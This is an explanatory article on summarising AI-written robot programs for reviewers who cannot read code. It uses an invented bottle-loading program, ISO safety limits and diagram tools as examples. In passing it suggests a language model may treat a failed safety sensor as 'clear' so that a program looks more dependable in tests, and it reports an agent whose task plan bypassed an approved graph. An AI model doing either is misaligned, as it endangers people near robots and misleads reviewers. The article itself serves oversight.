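# Plain-language summaries of AI-written robot programs for reviewers who do not code

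## What an AI-written robot program is, and what the lay reviewer is asked to approve

A robot program is code that specifies which movements and checks a robot makes, in what order and under what conditions. For decades specialists have written this code by hand, often in a language that works only on one manufacturer's machines. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now write it from a request in ordinary words. A machine operator or a carer can therefore get a program that works, or seems to, without being able to write or read code.

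Someone must still decide whether the program may run. A lay reviewer is a person who has to make that decision but cannot read code. The reviewer relies on a summary, which is any description of the program made for such a reader, whether prose, a list of steps or a diagram. The decision carries more weight than accepting a spreadsheet formula, because a mistake in a robot program can move a metal arm to the wrong place.

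### From a request to a program

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write programs for physical machines, uses the request "put the moka pot on the stove" as its running example. A program for this might find the pot in the camera image, estimate its position, choose a grasp on the handle, lift the pot, move it above the burner, lower it and let go. The language model writes code that calls functions and does not work out the motor currents itself. A function is a named piece of code that does one job whenever other code calls its name. Engineers give the model a library of functions for seeing, planning and moving.

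Most calls include values in brackets. In the library from *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026), `open_gripper()` takes no values, while `move_to(x,y,z)` takes the three coordinates of a point in space. A parameter is a value, such as speed, force, height or number of repeats, that sets how the robot performs an action.

The model needs a description of what the library contains. For *Alchemist*, a system for programming laboratory robots by chat, Karli, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the name, inputs and effect of every function, a list of the beakers and cylinders on the bench with their dimensions, and a worked example. They also told it not to call functions that might not exist. The Danish Technological Institute's *From a blank screen to finished code in minutes* similarly recommends giving the model a description of the task, the robot's script manual, and a file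 of good practice, such as moving above an object before going down to grip it. In the institute's block-stacking test, GPT-4's success rate rose from 75 to 100 percent once it had the manual and the advice.

Functions differ in how much detail they hide. Alchemist's library offered both `pour(target_name)`, which performs a whole pouring movement, and `move(x,y,z,roll,pitch,yaw)`, which puts the gripper at one position and angle. A program built from functions like `pour` is shorter and easier to follow, but more of what the robot will do is defined in the library, where someone reading the program cannot see it.

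The model writes code instead of listing the steps in words because code expresses quantities, repetition and geometry more precisely than sentences do. Code as Policies, the 2022 system whose name is now used for the whole method, had a model write programs in Python, a common programming language. Li and colleagues report that on long tasks with unfamiliar instructions its programs succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that worked in natural language. The code's precision also makes it unreadable to a lay reviewer.

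### How things stand in 2026

This year researchers began to give the work to coding agents, which are language models that can open files, run code, look at the result and revise. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs for eight jobs on a pair of real robot arms, including plugging in a charger, uncapping a bottle and packing shoes into a box. It tried each program on the arms, studied the failures and rewrote the code, and it could ask a person to guide the arms through a movement by hand. The team then froze each program, so that nobody could change it, and ran it 30 times with no person or model involved. The programs succeeded in 221 of the 240 runs, including all 30 for plugging in the charger and 25 of the 30 for packing bread.

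*Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in simulation. Frozen programs written by three agents averaged between 56% and 95% success on problems that hand-engineered planning software solved 47% of the time. Agents still fail at many tasks, however. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 456 deliberately hard tasks with simulated robots. The agents could rely only on the robot's sensors and usually had one attempt. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% of the tasks.

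Robot manufacturers offer something more modest, judging by their own claims, which are the only evidence available here. The German company KUKA (2025) presented its iiQWorks.Copilot, developed with Microsoft, as an assistant that turns a request in everyday language into code for the task. In *The biggest advantage is the time savings*, Götz (2025) quotes KUKA's Christian Schletter as saying the goal is to get a fully working program within minutes from one sentence about picking up boxes and stacking them in rows, columns and layers. The program would be ready for the robot's controller after validation on a digital twin (a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings). Schletter conceded that users still needed some basic knowledge of robot programming.

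The product seems to have shifted towards simulation since then. MTDCNC's *KUKA Launches AI-Assisted Simulation Field Test* (2026) reported in March that selected users were trying it as a tool for building simulated layouts. The current product page, KUKA's *iiQWorks.Copilot*, also describes creating and adjusting simulations through typed requests. The assistant runs on a computer, not on the robot controller, and KUKA says this lets customers validate its output before deployment. The same page advertises "intuitive use without prior knowledge", which seems at odds with what Schletter said.

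ABB claims less for its assistant, which answers questions and guides users step by step through writing RAPID, the company's programming language. On its product page, *ROBOT PROGRAMMING MADE FASTER, EASIER, AND MORE ACCESSIBLE*, ABB tells customers that they still need a baseline understanding of robotics and that the assistant "cannot program a robot entirely by itself". When it launched the assistant, though, ABB named "less experienced users" among the people it hoped to reach. Research has gone further. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026), a model wrote RAPID programs and corrected them in simulation, after people had prepared the work station, tools and signal connections. So the lay reviewer is not yet the typical customer for either company's assistant, but both companies are plainly trying to sell to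 people who know less about programming than their present customers do.

### Where approval falls

When a program is written in full before the robot moves, someone can review it first. RoboCritics shows the usual sequence. The user types a request, such as putting a green apple in a white box, and the model writes a program. The program runs in simulation, where automatic checks look for collisions, excessive speed and similar problems, and the model revises the code if the user asks for a fix. The user then watches the simulation to see whether the robot does what they wanted. The program goes to the real arm only after that. The Danish Technological Institute and KUKA also place the review after the simulation and before the program runs on the machine.

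Watching a simulation is useful, but it is not enough to justify approval. One of the charger programs in *ACE-CaP-0* was developed entirely in simulation and never succeeded on the real arms, because it could not grasp the plug. The simulated camera images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth sensor lacked the real sensor's blind spots at close range. This was a single development run, so it does not establish a general success rate. A simulation also shows only the situations that somebody chose to simulate. If every sensor works during the run, the reviewer will not see the effect of instructions that matter only when a sensor breaks.

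The reviewer is approving a set of rules rather than one particular movement. In a frozen program the rules stay fixed while the camera readings change, so the arm may move differently on every run, and the approval has to cover all of those runs.

Review also requires a program to approve, and some systems don't have one. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one agent writes and tests a set of tools, each a complete movement in code, and a second agent chooses the next tool after seeing the result of the last one. On five simulated tasks, two agents working this way succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 24% for programs that the same models wrote in advance with the same tools. A reviewer could approve the tools but not their order, which nobody knows beforehand. Other systems rewrite the program while the robot is working.

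That result probably does not hold everywhere. If it did, programs fit for advance approval would be falling out of use. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), frozen programs averaged 84% across 42 simulated tasks from the same benchmark, where the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra was 22%, though the two figures come from separate evaluations. The most likely reason the results differ is development time. Ge and colleagues' advance programs took minutes to write and run, whereas Li and colleagues report that PyRUA-REAL needed about 1.5 to 45 hours on its real two-arm station to reach a first success on the tasks it solved. Developing a program at length and then freezing it suits repetitive work, which is also where one-time approval makes the most sense.

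### Why the lay reviewer cannot simply read the code

Kim and colleagues list lab technicians and healthcare professionals among the people who should be able to give robots new tasks. These workers know their own work thoroughly but have no experience of controlling a robot. The same is true of an operator who knows exactly how a bottle should sit in a tray. That operator can judge well whether a program does the right thing, provided someone can tell them what it does.

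Showing lay reviewers the code does not achieve this, partly because they tend not to look at it. Alchemist hides its code editor by default and shows only the model's explanation in the chat. Four of the five life scientists who tried it never used the editor, while four of the five roboticists did. One of the scientists said, "I lack the confidence to examine the code". One of the 18 participants in the RoboCritics study said of accepting the automatic corrections, "I didn't really analyze it or take it in." Both studies were small, and neither measured what would have happened if the novices had tried to read the code.

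*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 university students who had completed one introductory Python course. Each student worked through five tasks. In each task, they first read a plain-language description of a short function and predicted its output for three inputs. Then they saw code that a language model had written for the same problem and predicted what that code would produce. Half of the tasks used faulty code, and the researchers warned the students that there might be mistakes. For example, one function was meant to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list, but a faulty version reversed the words back at the end.

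The students got all three predictions right in 59.3% of the tasks when working from the description, and in 32.5% when working from the code. Even when they had understood the description, they failed on the code more than half the time. Many had trouble with unfamiliar Python. More worryingly, 29 of the 32 students gave the same answer for the code as for the description at least once when the code did something else. They had worked out what the program was meant to do and assumed that the code did it. Only three said they were aware of having done so.

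It is unclear how much of this carries over to robots. The code came from Code Llama, a model that was strong in mid-2024 but is now long out of date, and current models make fewer mistakes of this kind. The functions also handled words and lists, not machinery. However, the students had taken a full course, which a lay reviewer has not. Someone who made the request and has been waiting for the result should also be at least as prone to reading the intention into the code.

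The study offers limited support for summaries because its plain descriptions stated what each function was supposed to do, not what the code did. A reviewer given such a description will understand it better than the code but may still approve a faulty program. The students also made mistakes with the plain descriptions in about four tasks out of ten.

### The bottle program

The program below is an invented example, printed in full. It makes a robot arm pick up bottles and load them into a tray.

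```python
def load_tray():
    try:
        clear = area_clear()
    except SensorError:
        clear = True
    if clear:
        while not tray_full():
            part = find("bottle")
            move_above(part, 0.10, speed=0.25)
            while not grip(part):
                move_above(part, 0.10, speed=0.25)
            move_to("tray", speed=1.0)
            release()
```

Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second. The first line defines the program as a function named `load_tray`, like the functions it calls. Indentation shows which lines belong together. Each indented line falls under the nearest line above it that starts further to the left.

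A reader needs only a few more terms to follow the program. A condition is a test that decides whether some lines run. In this program, `if clear:` decides whether everything below it runs, and `clear` is a name under which the program stores a yes or a no. A loop repeats lines for as long as a test holds, so `while not tray_full():` repeats them until the tray is full. An exception here means a branch the program takes when something fails. The words `try` and `except` mark one for the case where the area sensor reports an error.

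The last term, default value, means the value that a function uses when the code gives none. The call `grip(part)` specifies what to hold but not how much force to use, so the library applies its default of 140 newtons. A reviewer could not find that number by reading the thirteen lines.

A lay reviewer would see none of this. They might get one sentence in its place:

> The robot checks that the area is clear, then puts bottles in the tray until it is full.

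The summary sounds complete. It begins with a safety check, ends with a stopping point, and uses no words an operator would have to look up.

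## Listing what the summary must tell the reviewer

Checking a summary for omissions requires a list of everything it has to mention. The list has to come from the code, because rereading the summary will not reveal what it leaves out. A programmer or a software tool can compile the list, and the lay reviewer does not need to see it.

Each entry on the list is a safety-relevant feature, meaning a parameter, loop, condition or missing step that changes whether the robot can hurt someone or damage something. An omission is a fault in which the summary leaves out a feature of the code.

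The list should exist before anyone writes the summary. A programmer who writes the summary first and then checks the code may misread the code to match the summary, as Zi and colleagues' students did with their descriptions.

### Going through the program

Whoever compiles the list needs the library's documentation, the stored positions and the robot's settings as well as the program. It is easiest to read the code five times, looking for one group of features each time.

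The summary must first list the speed, acceleration, force and load for every call that moves the arm or closes the gripper, with the unit and source of each value. Units matter because the bottle program gives speeds in metres per second and safety standards give them in millimetres per second, so 0.25 and 250 can be the same speed. Distances also need a reference point. The call `move_above(part, 0.10)` puts the gripper 10 centimetres above some point on the bottle, but the code does not show which one. If it is the centre and the bottle is 25 centimetres tall, the gripper will aim 2.5 centimetres below the top of the neck.

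For each loop, the summary must state what event ends it, whether that event might never happen, and whether the code limits the number of repeats or the time. Without a limit, a loop that waits for a certain sensor reading could run forever if the sensor sticks.

Each condition or exception has at least two outcomes, and the list should start with all of them, including those the program has no code for. The bottle program has `if clear:` but no instructions for when the sensor reports that the area is not clear. In that case, the robot stays still and the program ends. This may annoy the operator but harms nobody, so the entry can come off the list.

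The summary must next list the program's checks, stating which movements each one protects and how many of them the robot makes before the check runs again. The finished job doesn't show this. In *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that has to count the conference rooms that have no markers. A program could report the right number without sending the robot to any room. They therefore recorded the sequence of actions and ran each program from several starting situations, with different rooms, objects and people.

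You can also use this method on paper by choosing a few awkward starting situations, such as an empty table, a bottle lying on its side or a broken sensor, and following the code through each one. This is the most likely way to find a missing step, since a missing step has no line of code to notice.

Finally, the summary's writer should look up every value that the program uses but does not state. For example, the `move_to(x,y,z)` command from Kim and colleagues does not include a speed, so the code does not show how fast the arm will move. The values of stored positions are also missing from the code. In the bottle program, `"tray"` is the name of a position that somebody recorded on the robot. If a colleague moves the tray and records the position again, the robot will behave differently even though the program has not changed.

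### Six features of the bottle program

If the look-ups show that the default acceleration is gentle, heights are measured from the top of the bottle, and the tray position is correct, then six entries remain.

| Feature | Where it is in the code | What the robot does | Nearest words in the one-sentence summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `except SensorError:` followed by `clear = True` | Treats a failed area sensor as "area clear" and starts work | "checks that the area is clear" |
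| B | `area_clear()` stands above the outer loop | Checks the area once, not before each bottle | "checks that the area is clear, then" |
| C | `while not grip(part):` | Keeps trying to grip, with no limit on attempts | None |
| D | `grip(part)`, with no force given | Grips with the library's default of 140 newtons | None |
| E | `speed=0.25`, later `speed=1.0` | Carries the bottle four times as fast as it approaches | "puts bottles in the tray" |
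| F | No line at all | Has no instructions for when it finds no bottle | "until it is full" |

The summary omits all six features. It is accurate when the sensor works, nobody walks in, every bottle is easy to grip and there are enough bottles to fill the tray, but the omitted features matter when any of these conditions is not met.

Feature A is easy to miss because the summary mentions the very check that has failed. A language model may write a branch like this so that a faulty sensor does not stop the job, which makes the program look more dependable in a test. With B, the check's result goes out of date. If the tray holds 24 bottles and each takes 15 seconds, the result is nearly six minutes old when the robot starts the last one.

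Some features are more dangerous together. When an arm keeps closing on a slippery bottle and gets no further (C), someone comes to see what is wrong. That person reaches into an area that the program will not check again (B), towards a gripper that closes with a force of 140 newtons on every attempt (D).

What happens in F depends on the library. If `find` returns nothing, the next line will probably fail and the arm will stop where it is. If `find` returns the object that most resembles a bottle, the arm may pick up a spray can or a thermos.

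### What four times the speed means

Feature E looks mild on paper, since 1.0 metre per second is a slow walk. But the energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. Suppose that the gripper and the bottle together have a mass of 5 kilograms:

- at 0.25 m/s, ½ × 5 × 0.25² = about 0.16 joules
- at 1.0 m/s, ½ × 5 × 1.0² = 2.5 joules

Four times the speed gives sixteen times the energy. A summary with the words "moves faster when carrying" would be true but would give the reviewer little idea of the difference.

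The calculation ignores the arm's own mass, so both results are too low. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the usual approximation, which adds half the mass of the arm's moving parts to the load. If those parts weigh 20 kilograms, the effective mass is 15 kilograms and the energies are about 0.47 and 7.5 joules, still a ratio of sixteen. They say the approximation often overestimates the effective mass but underestimates it in some arm positions.

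Only part of this energy goes into the person. Zanella and colleagues model a collision as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the soft tissue. The share of the energy that compresses the tissue is the person's effective mass divided by the sum of the two masses. The forearm has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, so a 5-kilogram load moving at 1.0 m/s puts about 0.7 of its 2.5 joules into a forearm that is free to recoil. If the forearm is trapped against a table, the tissue takes nearly all of the energy.

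In this model, the peak force on the tissue is proportional to speed, so the carrying move hits with four times the force of the approach. Peak force is the more useful number to compare with the safety limits, because they restrict force and pressure.

### The current limits on speed and force

In industry, those limits come from ISO 10218, a two-part safety standard that the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 1 covers the robot. Part 2 covers the complete installation, which ISO defines as including the task program and the objects the robot handles, so a new program changes an installation that somebody has already assessed. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can qualify as safe for people to work beside. A reviewer therefore learns little from hearing that the robot is a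 collaborative model.

The best-known speed limit is 250 millimetres per second, which IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives as the ceiling for reduced speed, a mandatory safety function. The limit applies in what KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* calls manual reduced speed, or teach, mode, in which a person controls the arm directly. It is not a general limit on automatic production, so the bottle program's 1.0 m/s does not by itself break the standard. Whether that speed is acceptable depends on how the installation protects people: with a fence, with a scanner that slows or stops the arm as someone approaches, or by limiting the force of contact.

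Only the weakest robots are unable to exceed 250 millimetres per second. According to *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a Class I robot has at most 10 kilograms of moving mass, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons, which is below the pain threshold for every body part that researchers tested. All other robots are Class II, and the bottle program needs a Class II robot.

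Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that Annex M of Part 2 lists limits for contact between a moving robot and 29 regions of the body. These limits come largely from an experiment that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. The gripper manufacturer Robotiq gives the limit for a slow squeeze of the hands and fingers as 140 newtons. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* gives the corresponding limit for the face as 65 newtons, with a pressure limit of 110 newtons per square centimetre. For impacts shorter than half a second, the limits for most of the body are at least twice as high. Annex M is guidance, but the standard requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures in applications where a person may come into contact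 with the moving robot.

The bottle program's default grip force happens to equal the limit for fingers, but only a measurement can show whether a gripper meets that limit. Robotiq points out that a gripper's maximum force is not the force a trapped finger receives, because the finger gives way and damps it. A different fingertip or a sharp edge may change the measured result.

Many manuals and papers attribute the contact limits to ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on people and robots sharing a workspace. Most of its requirements are now in Part 2 of ISO 10218, and Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits moved into Annex M unchanged. ISO (2016) still lists the specification as published, with a note that it is due for revision. Nelson Shea (2025), who led the ISO working group, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that it will eventually become a standard of its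 own. For now, the specification and Part 2 of ISO 10218 give the same contact limits.

A carer can rely on these numbers less than a machine operator can. Part 2 excludes healthcare, household robots and service robots that the public can approach, though it covers laboratories. The pain measurements came from healthy adults, and a frail patient may need much lower limits.

### What the safety controller enforces

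A safety controller, a separate and protected part of the control system, monitors the robot and stops it when it breaks a set limit, whatever the program commands. The functions in Part 1 include monitoring speed, checking that a stationary arm stays still, restricting where the arm can move, and limiting the time and distance it takes to stop. The installation can also limit contact force or keep a minimum distance between the arm and a person.

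These functions have to be far more dependable than ordinary code. One option Ferraro and colleagues describe for Class II robots is a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 in ten million per hour, or roughly one failure in 2.3 million hours. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standard also requires protection against unauthorised changes to the settings and a checksum, a short code computed from the settings that shows whether anyone has altered them. A language model that writes only the task program cannot loosen the limits.

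This changes how much some of the features matter. If the safety controller limits the arm to 0.5 m/s, the robot cannot complete a carrying move at 1.0 m/s, and E is more a nuisance than a danger. If a safety-rated scanner also monitors the area and connects directly to the safety controller, the arm stops when someone walks in, and A and B become much less dangerous. If `area_clear()` reads an ordinary camera and there is no scanner, the program's single check is the only protection. The thirteen lines do not show which of these is true, so the list has to record it.

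The safety controller also depends on the tool and load data that people enter. ISO 10218 has separate clauses on setting the payload and the tool centre point, the point on the tool whose position and speed the robot calculates. Suppose the arm swings in a circle with the recorded tool centre point one metre from the axis, moving at 0.25 m/s. If someone has since fitted a tool that reaches 20 centimetres further, its tip moves at 0.30 m/s, but the controller still calculates 0.25 m/s.

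The safety controller's speed and force readings cannot show some other hazards, such as the gripper holding the wrong object. ISO contrasts a small hot metal bolt, which can injure, with a large, harmless box of paper tissues. A bottle of acid may also weigh the same as a bottle of water, and the standard does not cover the hazards of handling acids.

A sharp load is the clearest case. ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. But the program determines what the robot picks up. Suppose the gripper has cracked a glass bottle and the broken edge touches 0.1 square centimetres of someone's face. A force of 11 newtons would reach the pressure limit of 110 newtons per square centimetre, but a safety controller set to stop the arm at the face's force limit of 65 newtons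 would not react.

### Reporting every value or only the unusual ones

The bottle program contains few numbers, so a summary could state them all. A program that stacks boxes in layers may contain hundreds, and its summary can report every value or only those outside a range set in advance.

If the summary reports everything, the reviewer has to find the one value that matters among many that do not. An operator reading forty lines of "moves at 0.25 m/s" may well skim past the line with 1.0, and could then approve the program without noticing E, even though the summary is complete.

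A summary that reports only values outside a set range is short enough for people to finish, but when a value is left out, the reviewer cannot tell whether it was acceptable, missing from the code or never compared with the range. The result also depends on who chose the range. Kim and colleagues' automatic speed check warns when part of the arm moves faster than 1 m/s. A carrying move at exactly 1.0 m/s would trigger no warning, even though it is four times the manual-mode limit. A range set for light loads would be just as misleading once the robot began to carry heavy ones.

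Checking values against a range also misses features that are not numbers, such as treating a failed sensor as a clear area, running a check only once, leaving a loop without a limit or omitting a step. A summary that reported only out-of-range values would omit A, B, C and F, however carefully somebody had set the range. It would report D only if the software looked up the library's default.

The summary should always state the features that are not numbers. For numbers, it should give the highest speed, force and load, say at which step each occurs, and cover the rest in one sentence, such as "all other movements are at 0.25 m/s or slower". If it uses a range, it should also state the range and who set it. This keeps the summary short without making the reviewer guess what an omission means. It can still hide a moderate speed in a dangerous place, such as beside someone's head, so the person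 compiling the list has to add those cases by hand.

### Checklist

The summary's writer should answer each question from the code, the library, the stored positions and the robot's settings. If nobody can find an answer, the writer should put "unknown" in the summary.

| Group | Question |
|---|---|
| Parameters | What are the highest speed, acceleration and force, and at which step does each occur? |
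| | How heavy is the load, and does the robot's payload setting match it? |
| | What is the unit of each value, and from which point does the robot measure each distance? |
| Loops | What ends each loop, and what happens if that event never comes? |
| | What is the largest number of repeats, or the longest time, that the code allows? |
| Conditions and exceptions | What does the robot do when each condition is false? |
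| | After each error, does the robot stop, wait or carry on moving? |
| | What happens if the object is absent, in the wrong position or the wrong object? |
| Checks | Which movements does each check protect, and does it run before every one of them? |
| | How long could a person be in the area before the next check? |
| Hidden values | Which values come from library defaults or stored positions, and what are they today? |
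| | Who can change them without changing the program? |
| Safety controller | Which limits does it enforce, and at what settings? |
| | Which of the program's own checks have no safety-rated device behind them? |
| | Could the load be sharp, hot, fragile or dangerous if it spills? |

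## Showing the program as blocks, flowcharts or graphs

Many robot tools show the program as a diagram rather than in sentences. Blocks are labelled shapes that slot together like puzzle pieces. A "repeat" block, for example, wraps around the steps it repeats. A flowchart has boxes and arrows, with a fork wherever the next step depends on a condition. A graph also has boxes and arrows, called nodes and edges, but an edge can show where data goes as well as the order of steps, such as a camera image going to the software that looks for a bottle.

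How far a reviewer can trust a diagram depends mainly on whether the diagram or the robot's code came first. In some systems, ordinary software generates the code from the diagram, so a wrong step in the diagram will also be wrong on the robot. In others, a language model draws the diagram from existing code. That diagram can look right when the code is wrong, and nobody could find the error by studying the diagram alone.

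### Generating the code from the blocks

A system from the University of Brescia, built for a small robot arm that picks things up and puts them down, starts from the diagram. Its blocks come from Blockly, Google's library for making block editors. *Integrating ChatGPT with Blockly for End-User Development of Robot Tasks* (Gargioni and Fogli, 2024) describes the system, and *Advancing End-User Development in Robotics with Large Language Models and Digital Twins* (Gargioni, 2025) extends it.

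Before asking for a task, the user has to add the objects, locations and movements it involves. To add an object, the user photographs it with the robot's camera and enters a name, a grip force and an approach distance. To add a location, the user pushes the arm to the spot and saves the position. To add a movement, such as shaking, the user guides the arm along the path and presses a button at each important point. The system stores all of this in a database under the names the user chose.

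Gargioni's example is a laboratory technician who wants the robot to shake a test tube and put it in a container, but only after the technician has touched the robot. The work then goes as follows:

1. The technician types or speaks the request. GPT-4o interprets it, and the chat shows what it has understood for the technician to correct or confirm.
2. GPT-4o writes the task as a JSON file, a text format that stores information under fixed headings. The file records what to pick up, what to do with it, where to put it, and any repetition or condition.
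3. Ordinary Python functions convert the file into Blockly's format and look up each object, location and movement in the database.
4. The technician checks the blocks and can replace, move or delete them.
5. A Python template reads the blocks and fills in the robot's instructions, which run in a simulation or on the arm.

The language model does nothing after step 2. If it misunderstands the request, the mistake will appear in the blocks, where the technician may notice it. The blocks and the program come from the same source, so they cannot diverge unless somebody edits the generated code afterwards. A fault in the template could still make the arm do something the blocks do not show, but the template is the same for every task, so programmers can test it thoroughly once.

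The blocks leave out the data that the database stores under each name. A block for picking up the test tube depends on a grip force that somebody entered when adding the test tube, perhaps months earlier. The block for the shaking movement shows its name but not the recorded points that define it. The container's position is also hidden, like the stored tray position in the bottle program. Running the simulation helps with recorded movements because the technician can watch them. Gargioni concedes, though, that the simulation needs to be more realistic, and the user has to set whether a condition such as the touch is treated as true or false.

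The chat accepts at most two levels of nesting, such as a repeat inside a condition. The chat in the 2024 version allowed none. Gargioni explains the current limit by saying that people struggle to put deeper logic into words even when talking to each other. The bottle program has three levels, because the loop that retries the grip is inside the loop that fills the tray, which is inside `if clear:`. An operator therefore could not have requested the program through the chat, but the block editor has no nesting limit and could display it.

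None of the blocks that Gargioni describes sets a speed or a response to a failed sensor, so a program made from them can't contain a line like the one behind feature A, which treats a failed sensor as a clear area. The template or the robot's own software still determines what the robot does when a sensor fails, and the reviewer doesn't see either one.

The 2025 paper includes no user evaluation. Gargioni reports mostly positive feedback from an earlier trial with pharmacists, but the version they tried had neither Blockly nor the simulation. The argument for the system therefore rests on how it works, which is a good argument for faithfulness but not evidence that lay reviewers understand the blocks.

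Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) have users assemble the blocks themselves in *Robo-Blocks*. Their language model helps a novice write a story about what a small social robot should do, turns the story into goals such as having the robot greet someone, and hints at which blocks to use. They wanted to keep users from relying too much on the model. They also cite research in which language models wrote robot programs reasonably well as text but struggled to build complete ones from blocks, though current models may do better. People who place every block themselves have less need for a summary, but they lose much of the convenience of asking an AI for a program.

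### Having a model draw the flowchart

*Cocobo* (Ge, Dai and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach with a service robot called Temi. The system can give the robot five commands: wait for a wake word, go to a place, say something, ask something, and detect whether a person is in front of it. The user describes a service in a chat, and GPT-4 generates a list of the user's likely requirements. Once the user confirms the list, the system produces code, a written explanation and a flowchart.

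To make the flowchart, GPT-4 reads the code and describes it in Mermaid, a simple text language for diagrams. A script then draws the boxes on the screen. If the user changes a box and presses "Sync Change", GPT-4 writes new code to match. The later discussion of mismatches covers the risks of this step. GPT-4 therefore translates in both directions, and no fixed rule ties a box to a line of code.

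The boxes describe the robot's actions in words instead of listing the actual parameters, so users can change the behaviour by rewriting a sentence. This is reasonable for a robot that moves between rooms and talks, but would be much less so for the bottle program, where a box reading "Carry the bottle to the tray" would be correct at any speed.

A model that draws a diagram from code can also make an intent error, which means showing what the code seems meant to do instead of what it does. Most programs that check an area stop when the check fails. A model could easily draw the bottle program that way, with an arrow from "sensor error" to "stop", and the flowchart would then make the program look safer than it is.

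Sixteen people aged 16 to 30, all with limited programming experience, tried Cocobo. Twelve found the flowchart an intuitive way to represent the code and said it helped them grasp the main steps quickly. Three found it difficult without basic programming knowledge and complained that repeated content after an update made changes hard to follow. One participant praised the flowcharts for their specific details but also said, "I'm not sure where it made changes."

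These are only opinions about the flowchart. Ge, Dai and colleagues did not test whether anyone would catch a planted mismatch between the flowchart and the code. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4 and should make far fewer mistakes in the conversion, but a flowchart with a mistake will still look the same as a correct one.

### What an editor does with code it cannot draw

Software can also turn code into a diagram or a list of steps by fixed rules, without a language model. Converting code to blocks is difficult because a block editor has a limited set of blocks, and code can contain almost anything.

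Microsoft's MakeCode, a programming editor for beginners, lets people switch between blocks and JavaScript, a common programming language. According to MakeCode's *JavaScript Block*, when the editor can't show a piece of code as ordinary blocks, such as a function that calls itself, it puts that code in a grey block. Users can move, copy or delete the grey block but cannot edit the code inside it, and the code is unchanged when they switch back to JavaScript.

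A lay reviewer should treat grey blocks as a bad sign, although MakeCode's *Starter Blocks*, a lesson for learners, calls them a good one because they mean that the learner has begun to write more complex code. In *Gray blocks ? and Null*, a post on the MakeCode forum, a teacher could not work out what the grey blocks meant or whether the game would still run without them. In *I'm stuck in JavaScript and can't convert back to blocks!*, a user who knew very little JavaScript received a friend's changes, after which the editor would not show any blocks and gave only the message "Oops, something went wrong".

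Both results are frustrating for someone who wants to make a game but acceptable for someone who has to approve a robot program. A grey block marks the part that the reviewer has not seen, and a refusal leaves nothing to approve by mistake. By contrast, a language model asked for a flowchart will usually produce a plausible box even for code it has misread. A diagram tool for lay reviewers should therefore keep the grey block, and nobody should approve a program containing one until a programmer has explained it.

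### Graphs that the robot runs

A robot can also follow a graph directly, without separate code. *GaP*, short for Graph-as-Policy (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), uses this approach for repetitive work in which the objects vary, such as packing groceries. AI agents build the graph from a library of 51 skills, rehearse it in simulation and revise it. A program called an interpreter then runs the finished graph without the agents. In tests, a real robot arm running the graphs fetched the right grocery item in 25 of 25 trials and plugged in USB-C cables in 121 of 130.

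The graph structure mainly helps the agents; Chen, Xie and colleagues did not choose it to help lay reviewers. When they had a single small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, write free-form Python for the grocery tasks, the success rate fell to zero because the model kept getting small details of the function calls wrong. The coding agents in ACE-CaP-0 have shown that stronger models can manage without a graph. Still, developers have their own reasons to use graphs, so lay reviewers will probably see more of them.

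The graph for the cable task has four nodes, which align the plug with the port, touch the port, insert the plug and extract it. Any operator could follow these steps, but the node names don't show the forces involved. The insertion node tests each possible position with less than 10 newtons and accepts the insertion once the plug is more than 6 millimetres deep at 30 newtons. The extraction node wiggles the cable twice a second while it pulls and keeps sideways force below 20 newtons. Nodes can also contain Python that the agents wrote themselves, so a reviewer who opens one may have to read code.

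The rehearsals also change the graph. For a stovetop popcorn task, the agents replaced the method for grasping the pan, changed the prompt for finding its handle and adjusted where the arm set the pan down. Success in simulation rose from 33% to 94%. In a separate round for speed, they cut the time per cycle by up to 57%, partly by adjusting how the arm moves. The system rejects a change that lowers the success rate or lengthens the cycle in 100 new trials, but neither measure shows how hard the arm would hit a person. Some changes alter the graph's shape and others only the values inside a node, so a reviewer should approve the graph after the rehearsals have ended and needs to see the new values as well as the new shape.

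A graph can control every movement and still contain almost nothing about the task. For *TAMPAgent*, Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues (2026) adapted Graph-as-Policy in November to compare it with their own planning system. They used simulated household tasks, such as finding an apple in a kitchen and putting it on a plate. GPT-6 Astra could move the robot only by running a graph that had passed an automatic check. One helper agent wrote graphs for it and another reviewed them.

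In the episodes the researchers inspected, the agent had a single generic graph built that observed the scene, carried out whichever action the agent named, and observed again. The agent ran this graph once per action, up to 179 times in an episode. The plan for the task stayed in the agent's conversation, so a reviewer who checked only the graph would not have seen it.

These episodes may not be typical of Graph-as-Policy. Mishra and colleagues had removed the rehearsals and the skill library, which were unsuited to their robot, and had set the model to low reasoning effort. The robot also had to search for things, so no one could have planned every step in advance. But the episodes show that requiring every movement to go through an approved diagram is not enough. Reviewers can protect themselves by asking whether the same diagram would fit a completely different job, which would mean that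 it does not show them the program.

### Languages meant to be readable

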